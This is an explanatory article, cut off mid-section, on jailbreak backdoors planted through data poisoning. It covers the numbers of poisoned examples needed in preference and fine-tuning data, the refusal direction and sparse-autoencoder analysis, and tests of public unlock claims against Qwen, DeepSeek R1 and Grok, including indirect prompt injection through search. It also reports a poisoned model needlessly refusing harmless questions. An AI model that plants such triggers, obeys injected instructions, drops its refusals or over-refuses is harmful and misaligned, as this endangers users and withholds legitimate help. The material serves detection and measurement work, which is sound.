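# Persistent jailbreak triggers: planted phrases that switch off a language model's refusals, and how they are found and removed

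## What a jailbreak trigger is and how its effect is measured

A jailbreak trigger is a word or phrase that makes a language model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, because someone planted examples of it in the model's training data. This is a form of data poisoning, which means adding training examples that teach a model something its developer did not intend. The result is a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. Ordinary safety tests tend to miss backdoors because the testers do not know which phrase to type.

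A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Most jailbreaks work without a planted phrase, and much of the confusion about "trigger phrases" comes from failing to distinguish jailbreaks in general from planted triggers.

### Where refusals come from

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens. After this stage, a model doesn't refuse. If it is given the opening of a harmful document, it continues the document. Souly and colleagues could not measure a jailbreak trigger during pre-training because there was no refusal yet to remove, so they studied other backdoors,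 such as a phrase that makes the model switch from English to German.

A language model at first only continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, SPY Lab's summary of its own experiments, describes the usual steps. The developer first trains the model on example conversations. People then compare pairs of replies and choose the safer one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give replies that the reward model scores highly.

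Models learn to refuse during this stage. The behaviour is stored in the same weights as their knowledge of grammar and geography, not in a separate filter. Refusal is also a matter of probability, because models usually choose their words partly at random. A model may refuse a request on the first try and answer it on the fifth.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, and some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, writes the change to a matrix of the model's parameters as ΔW = W − W_ref, where W is the matrix after fine-tuning and W_ref is the same matrix before it. Any trigger installed by fine-tuning is somewhere in these differences, mixed with everything else the model learned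 during fine-tuning.

### A backdoor as a conditional policy

In a harmless example from Khilar, a small model answers questions about capital cities, and users often suggest an answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model says Lima. Khilar then poisoned part of the training data so that, after a certain two-word phrase, the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. When such a backdoor works, the model agrees nearly every time the phrase is present. Without the phrase, it still answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it did before the poisoning, and its ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal the phrase.

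Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put the general case as a conditional policy. Write x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger. A language model is a probability distribution over outputs given an input, p(y | x), and a backdoored model is two such distributions with a switch between them:

p(y | x) = t(y | x) if T is in x, and b(y | x) otherwise.

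Here b is the model's baseline, or normal, behaviour, and t is the target behaviour taught by the poisoning. For a jailbreak trigger, b is refusing harmful requests and t is answering them. The two may look the same on a harmless request, because there is no refusal to remove. Testing a suspected phrase on a request for a recipe or homework help therefore shows very little.

T need not be a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists earlier work in which the trigger was the act of fine-tuning the model, or a set of short strings scattered over a conversation. Real backdoors also often respond, though less reliably, to inputs that only resemble T, so the on/off switch in the formula is an idealisation.

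### Three things that all get called trigger phrases

The planted phrase is the one defined above. Its power comes from the training data, and the words themselves can be arbitrary.

A computer search can also find strings that get past a model's refusals. It tries many changes to a string and keeps those that make the model more likely to comply. The resulting string is often gibberish, and it can work on a model that nobody has poisoned. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) distinguish backdoors, which an adversary plants deliberately, from strings found by search, most of which arise as artefacts of training.

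An ordinary persuasive jailbreak works through its content, for example by setting up a role-play or by putting the request in the past tense as if asking about history. SPY Lab notes that jailbreaks of this kind act on the finished model without altering its training.

Someone who has found a phrase that works wants to know which of these it is, and the fact that it works does not settle the matter. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, shows this rather well. As Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe it, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a model, ten for each of 100 target outputs, and contestants had to work back from the outputs to the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best run that scored 0.987 out of 1 at producing the target outputs and 0.167 at matching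 the planted triggers. Random guessing scored 0.14 on the match. So even in a model riddled with planted triggers, the strings that search found were mostly not the planted ones. (These triggers produced fixed pieces of text and did not remove refusals, but the same problem of attribution arises.)

Rewording the phrase is a better test, because a phrase that works through its meaning should still work when paraphrased. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) tried this on a robot-control model with a planted trigger word in brackets, which took effect together with a particular state of the robot. The exact word set off the bad behaviour 67% of the time, and variants in lower case or with added spaces did so 69% of the time. Plain-English paraphrases never worked. Two unrelated words in the same brackets worked 48% and 32% of the time, so the model had learned the format as well as the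 word. The trigger therefore depended on its form rather than its meaning. A jailbreak string found by search also depends on its form, so the paraphrase test mainly rules out the possibility that a phrase works by persuading the model.

Bhasin and colleagues tested whether small changes to a jailbreak trigger could show if it was planted or found by search. They used triggers that researchers had planted in five Llama 2 models for a competition, and strings that contestants had found by search. They either altered a few characters or appended a harmless instruction, such as a request to be brief, and measured how much the harmfulness of the replies changed. It changed less for the planted phrases in all five models under both kinds of change. Using the size of the change to classify the phrases gave an AUC of 0.90 for appended instructions and 0.84 for character changes, where 0.5 is guessing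 and 1 is perfect. This is useful evidence but not proof, because one planted phrase also lost most of its strength, with a 73% change in score, and every searched string in the set came from a poisoned model.

Stronger evidence needs access that outsiders rarely have. One test is to run the phrase on a copy of the model from before the suspect training. If the phrase already works on that copy, the training did not plant it, whereas a phrase that works only afterwards is a result of the training. It may still be an accident, since Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a well-meaning user can include poisoned data without knowing it. Testing the phrase on another company's model gives much weaker evidence, because a string found by search may also fail there. Finding the poisoned examples themselves settles the question.

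### Attack success rate and its two controls

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers when the trigger is present. It means little unless it is compared with the rate without the trigger and the rate with a similar but different string. The second comparison is called the near-trigger test. The numbers below are invented, and they assume that each model gets the same 300 harmful requests once under each of the three conditions.

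| What accompanies the request | Model A answers | Model B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 of 300 (2%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |
| The trigger | 282 of 300 (94%) | 282 of 300 (94%) |
| A similar phrase | 9 of 300 (3%) | 213 of 300 (71%) |

Both models refuse almost every request that stands alone, and both have an attack success rate of 94% with the trigger. Changing the phrase slightly brings back Model A's refusals, but a similar phrase still has most of the trigger's effect on Model B. Model B may have learned the backdoor loosely, or it may comply whenever something strange precedes a request. Testing a few unrelated phrases of the same length would help to distinguish these explanations. Souly and colleagues instead report the two controls as the share of requests where the model behaves normally. They call these measures clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy, and for Model A they would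 be 98% and 97%.

Some real backdoors rarely respond to phrases similar to their trigger, while others often do. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to drop its refusals after a three-word trigger, similar phrases rarely set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to print a fixed sentence after a five-token trigger, then tested them with random fragments of it. A single token was enough about half the time in a very small Gemma model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded often, especially to three tokens or more, and Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. They saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. A phrase may therefore be a planted trigger even if similar phrases often have the same effect.

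A trigger's effect can also depend on its position in the prompt, so it is worth testing more than one. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) put three backdoors into Llama-2-7B-Chat. For one of them, the model answered 33 of 50 requests with the trigger at the start and only 9 of 50 with it at the end, so someone who tried that phrase only at the end could easily have dismissed it. Li, Han and colleagues nevertheless conclude that position hardly matters. They also found that alternative words, made by simple splitting rules, unlocked harmful answers in backdoored models.

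In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain why attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare. The rate depends heavily on the number of tries. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries (the number in one study they examine) is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. They also gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 published test requests with no jailbreak and sampled 50 replies to each, at a setting that made the replies highly random. 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. A phrase that has no effect can therefore look like a trigger if it gets ten tries and the control gets only one.

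The measured effect also depends on which requests are tested. In the study that published those 160 requests, the models answered between 31% and 52% of them when asked once without a jailbreak, partly because many were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge, usually another language model, which decides whether a reply counts as an answer or a refusal. If the true success rate is α, and the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures as successes, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two models. The judge's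 errors can also distort comparisons within one model if an odd-looking trigger produces garbled replies that the judge mistakes for compliance, so it helps to read a sample of the replies.

### What zero failures in n trials shows

Often the result is a zero: the phrase went in 300 times and the model refused 300 times. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive what follows from such a count, for small medical trials in which no patient comes to harm. If the true rate is π and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − π)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − π)^n = 0.05 and solving gives

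π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 3/n when n is large. For 300 trials the exact bound is 0.99% and the shortcut gives 1%, so 0 of 300 leaves a success rate of up to about 1% possible. With ten trials the exact bound is 26%, which is hardly a reassurance.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same bound to safety tests of AI models. If a model fails on none of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used set, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. A model with a true failure rate of one in a thousand would still pass every prompt in a test of that size 59% of the time.

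The formula assumes that trials are independent, but test prompts seldom are. Suppose the 300 prompts are 30 requests, each worded ten ways. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated. With m = 10 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 300 prompts provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. The bound then nearly doubles, to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this figure as an approximation, but positive correlation certainly raises the bound.

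A "0%" reported alone is less informative than a small count, since one success in 300 also rounds to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) observes that a reported 0% with no denominator or rounding rule does not even establish that the count was zero.

The bound also covers only inputs like those in the test. If the model refuses 300 harmful requests that contain a suspected phrase, the phrase's success rate is below about 1% for that kind of request, with the phrase in that position, on that version of the model. If the model refuses 300 harmful requests that contain no trigger, the result limits how often it answers plain harmful requests, but not how often it answers requests with a trigger.

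## How a phrase comes to switch off refusals

### Mislabelled preferences and the reward model

Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich's SPY Lab introduced the jailbreak trigger in 2023. They imagined a dishonest worker, one of the people who compare replies during post-training, who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful of two replies as the safer one. To simulate this, they altered part of Anthropic's public set of comparisons and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the result.

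The reward model gives a score r(p, x) to a reply x to a prompt p. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

L = −log σ(r(p, x_chosen) − r(p, x_rejected)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen reply scores well above the rejected one. In an honest comparison of this kind the chosen reply is the safer one, and in a mislabelled comparison it is the more harmful one. Only the trigger reliably separates the two groups, so the reward model can fit both only if the trigger reverses the order of its scores.

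SPY Lab measured accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the safer reply higher. With 0.5% of the comparisons mislabelled (212 conversations), the trigger cut accuracy from 75% to 44%, averaged over the two model sizes. If the trigger had only made the scores random, accuracy would have fallen to about 50%.

| Share mislabelled | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
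|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

A reward model that is right 74% of the time would be right 26% of the time if the trigger reversed every judgement, so the 27% in the bottom row is close to a complete reversal. Accuracy without the trigger barely changes, so an ordinary test of the reward model would not reveal the problem. SPY Lab got similar results with six other strings, one of them a single token, so the choice of word hardly matters.

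### From the reward model to the chat model

Corrupting the reward model was easier than getting the trigger to work in a chat model trained with it. SPY Lab used poisoned reward models to train chat models, then tested the chat models on 224 prompts with and without the trigger. The trigger worked only once about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100 conversations, were mislabelled. This threshold was about the same for both model sizes.

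The chat model is harder to corrupt because it writes its own replies during reinforcement learning. The dishonest worker can decide which of two existing replies wins a comparison, but can't control what the chat model writes later. The chat model learns the trigger only if it happens to write something harmful after a prompt containing the trigger and then receives a high score. At a mislabelling rate of 0.5%, only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger. More mislabelling adds more such prompts and makes the reward model's reversed scores more extreme. The training objective also penalises replies that differ greatly from those of the starting model, which probably slows this learning further. SPY Lab suspects that the method also tolerates some bad labels, since honest annotators often disagree.

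The 5% figure also assumes that the same prompts appear in both stages and that nobody checks the labels, both of which help the attacker. A rate of 3% was enough when the chat model was trained on the prompts twice, though the effect was weaker than at 5%. That rate was also enough when all the mislabelled prompts concerned murder, but then the trigger had little effect on other harmful topics.

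If reinforcement learning is what makes poisoning hard, a training method without it should be easier to poison. One such method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chat model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, summarises a study in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt a model trained this way. But in the study's most effective attacks, the attacker chose which examples to poison, so the training method alone does not explain the tenfold gap.

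### In fine-tuning, the number of examples matters more than their share

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the obstacle because the training data contain the answers the model learns to imitate. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mix of ordinary instructions and harmful requests. Half of the harmful requests contained the trigger and were paired with harmful answers, while the other half had no trigger and were paired with refusals. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each combination five times.

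The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues used a program that searches for simple formulas to describe their results, and for Llama it found

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where ASR is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. The average error was 0.007, or less than one percentage point. The formula gives these curves:

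| Poisoned examples | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% | 84% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

The rows show the effect of adding clean data, which is small except when there are very few poisoned examples, and the columns show the effect of adding poisoned examples. According to the formula, a 50% success rate requires about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000, or 1.7% and 0.02% of the data respectively.

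The formula describes the range that Souly and colleagues tested and shouldn't be applied outside it. Its predictions can't exceed 86%, yet one of their models, trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, answered 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data points.

The researchers also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and saw the same pattern. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama to lose its refusals, and they could not tell why because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models. Their formula for GPT-3.5-Turbo's attack success rate, ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β), comes from a harmless backdoor that switches the reply to German. The formula gives 80% success at about 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the paper's text gives 50 to 90. Rounding the constant to 0.9 could explain the gap, but the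 figures in the text are safer to use.

A hundred times more clean data probably makes so little difference because clean examples do not contain the trigger. They teach the model almost nothing about how to respond after that phrase, so training on them does little to weaken the association.

The number of poisoned examples required does, however, depend on how the model is trained. In the German-switching experiments, it rose from 20 to 90 when the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model's parameters, fell to a sixteenth of its highest value. The number also depends on where the poisoned examples appear in the data. The curves above are for poisoned examples scattered at random. When all of them came at the end of a run of 10,000 examples, 20 were too few and 100 were enough.

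Two results from SPY Lab seem to contradict this account. One is its conclusion that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. SPY Lab based this on finding that two passes over data with 3% poisoned worked less well than one pass with 5% poisoned, but a second pass repeats the same prompts rather than adding new ones. It also kept its dataset at one size, so the number and the share always rose together. Souly and colleagues varied the two separately, which makes theirs the better test, at least for supervised fine-tuning. None of these experiments did the same for reinforcement learning.

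Supervised fine-tuning on SPY Lab's poisoned data did not produce a trigger that worked on new requests, even at a 10% poisoning rate, whereas Souly and colleagues' trigger worked on test questions that were not in the training data. The difference probably comes from the training examples. SPY Lab trained on whichever reply had won a comparison, and many of the "harmful" winners were short or only mildly harmful. Souly and colleagues started from a model that already refused reliably, and they kept only answers that a grader judged to comply with the request.

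The poisoned examples don't have to contain anything harmful. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a backdoor in which the model learns to reply affirmatively whenever the trigger is present, and then does the same for harmful requests. Screening training data only for harmful content would miss these examples.

A poisoned model can also refuse more readily than a clean one, and so seem safer. Souly and colleagues tested one of their poisoned models on harmless questions that sound harmful. It refused 39% of them, compared with 29% for a model fine-tuned without poison and 6% for the original Llama.

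### The refusal direction

These experiments show what is in the training data and how the trained model responds. Researchers are less certain what the trigger changes inside the model, but they can measure some of it.

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer reads and adds to. The running total is known as the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these lists for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. If μ is the average activation for the harmful requests and ν the average for the harmless ones, the refusal direction is

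r = μ − ν.

The reading for a new request is calculated by scaling r to length 1, multiplying each number in the request's activation x by the matching number in the scaled r, and adding up the products. A high reading means the activation lies far along the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction causes refusals or only accompanies them. Erasing it from a model's activations stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. They got such results in 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Refusal in these models therefore depends heavily on one quantity that training can change, which may help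 explain why a few dozen examples are enough to make refusal conditional on a phrase.

Arditi and colleagues also found that jailbreak strings found by computer search suppress the same direction. A low reading along that direction when a phrase is present is therefore not evidence that someone planted the phrase.

Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. With that direction removed, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered 80% of a set of harmful requests without its standard safety instructions, but only 23% with them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, and the directions differed. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of tasks the model cannot do. However, pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, making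 it refuse more harmful requests and needlessly refuse more harmless ones.

### Whether the model still recognises the harm

A trigger could switch off refusals in two ways. It could make a harmful request look harmless to the rest of the model, or it could leave the recognition of harm intact and block only the refusal that normally follows. In the second case, a monitor that reads the model's activations could still detect the harmful request.

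A planted phrase could in principle stop a model from recognising a request as harmful, or it could stop only the refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's activations. Under some jailbreaks, the model stopped refusing while its activations still marked the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Where the directions are nearly at right angles, an input can suppress one without affecting the other.

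The most direct evidence on planted triggers comes from Li and colleagues, who compared activations in a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. In the first layer, the trigger made little difference to the activations for harmful requests. By the middle layers, it had moved them towards the activations for harmless requests. In layer 31, near the output, they were more similar to those for harmless requests than to those for harmful requests without the trigger. Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as a harmless one.

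The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. Late layers prepare the reply, and a model that is about to answer a question will be in a similar state whether or not the question is harmful. The overall similarity would rise even if a smaller component of the activation still marked the request as harmful. The shift in the middle layers is harder to explain this way, but settling the question would require measuring the harmfulness direction separately. Li and colleagues do have some causal evidence that they found relevant parts of the model, since weakening a small set of neurons that respond to the trigger greatly reduced its effect.

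Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, took readings along the refusal direction in a backdoored Llama 2 model. Their trigger was a word in the model's earlier reply rather than in the user's message. They built 100 pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair ended with the same harmful request and differed only in whether the model's earlier reply contained the trigger or a neutral word. The refusal reading was lower with the trigger in 95 of the 100 pairs.

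The reading fell consistently but modestly, from an average of 71.0 to 67.9, or about 4%. It is hard to say whether a drop of 3 is enough to stop a refusal without the reading for harmless requests on the same scale. Zhang and colleagues also did not restore the reading to see whether refusals came back. Their result fits the idea that triggers act through the refusal direction, but a trigger could equally act elsewhere and lower this reading as a side effect.

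### Detecting a trigger and controlling the response

The part of a model that detects a trigger may not be the part that changes its behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) distinguished these parts by studying harmless backdoors in Gaperon, a family of English-French models with deliberately planted triggers that make them continue an English text in French or German.

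Antoun and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" drawn from a large collection. A feature may correspond to something recognisable, such as French text or a particular phrase. They looked for features that were active on prompts with the trigger and inactive on ordinary text and on plain requests for translation. They scored each feature with F1, which reaches 1 only if the feature is active on every prompt with the trigger and on nothing else.

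They then tested whether the features controlled the change of language. If a feature did, switching it off should stop the change, and switching it on without the trigger should cause it. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, features with near-perfect F1 scores appeared in all three places they examined: the attention component (which moves information between tokens), the feed-forward component (which processes each token separately), and the residual stream. One attention feature for the French trigger had a perfect score, but switching it off had no effect, and switching it on produced French only 1% of the time.

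Features in the residual stream controlled the response. Removing a selected group of them cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and a similar intervention cut German from 92% to zero. Activating a single feature without the trigger produced French 89% of the time. The same approach almost never produced German, perhaps because less than 1% of Gaperon's training text is in German. A behaviour can therefore be easy to suppress but hard to induce, so failing to induce it by activating a feature doesn't prove that the feature is irrelevant.

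Two earlier studies of Gaperon, summarised by Antoun and colleagues, traced how the model processes its triggers. Early attention layers combine the words of the French trigger at the position of its last token. The signal passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary tests for language do not detect, and the last layer turns it into French words. The triggers rely on the components the model already uses for French and German rather than on a separate circuit. By the final layer, the features that best match the trigger mostly reflect that the output will be French, and removing them there has no effect.

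It is uncertain how much of this carries over to refusals. Switching language calls up an ability, whereas a jailbreak trigger has to suppress a learned behaviour, possibly in other layers. The distinction between detecting the trigger and controlling the output probably carries over, because it follows from how information passes through any such model. If a feature in a suspect model responds perfectly to a phrase, that is good evidence that the model has learned the phrase, but much weaker evidence that removing the feature will remove the backdoor.

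The inspection is also harder when the phrase is unknown. Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on text without the triggers, as an outside auditor would have to. These autoencoders still contained features that could switch the language, but finding the path from trigger to behaviour required examples containing the trigger.

### How exact the phrase has to be

Published results seem to conflict on how closely a phrase must match the planted one. The poisoned Llama model that Souly and colleagues studied in most detail answered 96% of harmful requests with the trigger, none without it and 7% with a similar phrase. But fragments of the trigger often activated the backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested at Microsoft, and in a very small Gemma model a single token was enough. Li and colleagues conclude that a trigger's exact form is largely irrelevant.

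The last claim is too strong for the data behind it. Li and colleagues tested only fragments of the original phrase as alternative triggers, such as its first half or its last few letters, and these worked 6% to 70% of the time. In one backdoored Qwen2.5 model, the full trigger worked on 25 of 50 requests and its last three letters on only 3. In Llama 2, the full trigger worked on 35 of 50 and the same three letters on 16. The trigger's exact form therefore matters, although many fragments keep a good part of the effect. Li and colleagues also didn't test unrelated phrases, which would have shown how much of the effect came from a general weakening of refusals.

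The results disagree partly because the researchers tested different inputs. A fragment of the trigger contains some of the tokens the model learned to respond to. The similar phrases tested by Souly and colleagues were different strings that looked like the trigger, and they may have shared few of its tokens. A model can respond to half of the real phrase and still ignore a lookalike, so high near-trigger accuracy does not show that fragments would fail.

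The training data matter too. Souly and colleagues paired every poisoned example with a harmful request that had no trigger and received a refusal, so their model was repeatedly trained to refuse when the phrase was absent. Li and colleagues describe a set-up in which every harmful request used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger. Training of that kind does less to tie a model's compliance to the whole phrase.

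Training can make a trigger even stricter. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a backdoor trained with counterexamples so that it responds only when four particular words appear in the right order. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could use extra training in the same way to stop near misses from activating a backdoor. A trigger's strictness can also change unintentionally. In the pre-training experiments by Souly and colleagues, similar phrases set off the backdoor more often just after poisoning, but further training on clean text soon corrected this.

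Even similarly trained models differ in how they respond to parts of a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared three model families with the same trigger and target, and found that fragments worked far better on some than on others. One punctuation mark from the trigger was enough for the small Gemma model, while some other models responded to phrases similar in meaning to the trigger. A backdoor that makes a model output a fixed sentence, like theirs, may be easier to set off than one that removes refusals, but Li and colleagues showed that fragments can remove refusals too.

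A planted phrase can work only in its exact wording or also in altered forms, depending on the model and on what its training data contrasted with the trigger. Someone who suspects a phrase should test pieces of it as well as lookalikes. If a piece works nearly as well as the whole, the suspected phrase may itself be only part of a longer trigger. If every variation fails, the phrase could still be a planted trigger, because someone may have trained the model to respond only to the exact wording.

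## Testing a phrase that is said to unlock a deployed model

Public reports of a phrase that unlocks a commercial model usually consist of a social media post and a few screenshots. Outsiders can't inspect the training data and rarely have the model's parameters, but they can learn a good deal by comparing the phrase's effect with that of well-chosen alternatives.

### The claims about Qwen and DeepSeek

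The best-known claim came in early 2025 from Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker with a large following on X and GitHub. The day after Alibaba released its model Qwen 2.5-Max, Pliny claimed to have unlocked it with an 11-word prompt. In the announcement, quoted in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny wrote that the prompt used Qwen's search tool to fetch instructions that Pliny had put on the internet months earlier through L1B3RT4S, a public collection of jailbreak prompts.

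Pliny showed Qwen printing obscene lyrics by the rapper Cardi B. That is weak evidence about refusals in general, since a model that prints rude lyrics may still refuse to help with a weapon. Commenters said they had done the same with other models, but The Stack gives no success rates.

By Pliny's account, the phrase worked through search, so Qwen's parameters need not have contained any trace of it. Some observers called this poisoned training data, but Pliny did not. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, told The Stack that it was indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material it reads while answering. He added that it could become data poisoning if a model were later trained on the same GitHub pages.

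The claim about training concerns another model, DeepSeek's R1. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) wrote that a prompt unlocked R1 without a live internet connection, and that it worked only because DeepSeek had trained the model on Pliny's public jailbreaks. They also cite a July 2024 prediction by Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI, that text planted online would take about six months to affect new models. R1 came out in January 2025.

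The timing fits, but it would fit any text that was online in mid-2024, planted or not. Figueroa and Pliny report no success rate, no results for similar prompts and no evidence from the training data. They infer from the prompt's success that R1 was trained on the collection. But the prompt named Pliny and explicitly asked the model to behave like a jailbroken one, so it might have worked on a model that was never trained on the collection.

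The proposed route is at least possible because, as Anthropic points out, anyone can publish text that might end up in a model's training data. But web text mostly enters during pre-training, and the experiments that produced working jailbreak triggers poisoned later stages of training. A phrase learned from the web would also have to survive the safety training that follows.

### Did live search fetch the text?

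The first explanation to rule out is search, because it can produce almost the same behavior as a planted trigger. Willison (2025), in *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection*, describes a harmless case. Grok 3, the chatbot that xAI runs on X, apparently searched X for relevant posts whenever it answered. Fabian Stelzer posted a made-up word with an instruction, in decorative characters, to write a haiku about an AI product. When a user then typed the word, Grok 3 wrote the haiku.

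Stelzer compared this to inserting a "glitch token", a token that makes a model behave strangely. xAI had not retrained the model. Grok 3 looked up the word, found the post and followed the instructions in it. A tester who didn't know about the post would probably have taken this for a strict backdoor, because a slightly different word would not have led Grok 3 to the post. The near-trigger test therefore can't distinguish a planted trigger from a search result.

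The control is to repeat the test with search turned off. A switch in a chat app may leave other kinds of retrieval running, so the company's developer interface with no tools attached is safer. R1 allows an even cleaner test because it is an open-weight model, which a tester can run on a machine with no network connection. If the phrase stops working without search, the fetched text was probably responsible, but if it still works, search was not necessary.

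Timing can also help show whether a phrase works because of search or training. A new post can affect a model with search almost immediately, but through training it can only affect versions trained after it appears. If a phrase starts to work on an unchanged model shortly after someone publishes it, training is not the reason.

### Did the model memorise text that nobody planted for it?

Even with search off, a phrase may work because of training text that nobody wrote to poison a model. People copy popular jailbreaks into forums, articles and test sets, and models learn from the copies. SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025) describes a test in which a well-known prompt, more than a year old, got xAI's Grok 4 to give violent instructions. The test can't show whether Grok 4 had learned from earlier copies what kind of reply usually follows that prompt, or whether the prompt was simply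 persuasive.

Pliny's collection raises the same difficulty. Stuart Millar of the security company Rapid7 described it to The Stack as a set of jailbreaks that people can apply to different models. People had reason to publish and copy these prompts whether or not any developer would train on them, so even if DeepSeek's training data contained the whole collection, that would not show that someone had put it there to change R1.

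A useful control is to replace Pliny's name with an invented one and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the invented name works just as well, the model's knowledge of Pliny is irrelevant. If only the real name works, that knowledge matters, but the model could have learned it from news stories about Pliny as easily as from the jailbreaks.

Testers can also try the phrase on a model from before the suspect training, which here means a version whose training data ended before the text appeared, with search turned off. If the phrase works only on later versions, the text still may not be the cause, because companies change many other things between versions.

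Neither control separates planted text from copied text, because a model can learn the same association from both. The person who publishes the text could make the two easier to tell apart by inventing ten meaningless phrases, linking each to the same harmless behaviour, and publishing five of them chosen at random. If later models responded to those five but not to the five kept private, that would be convincing evidence that publication caused the response. Figueroa and Pliny report no such comparison.

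### Does the phrase work as an ordinary prompt?

If a prompt also works on models it wasn't written for, that is some evidence that it persuades models in general.

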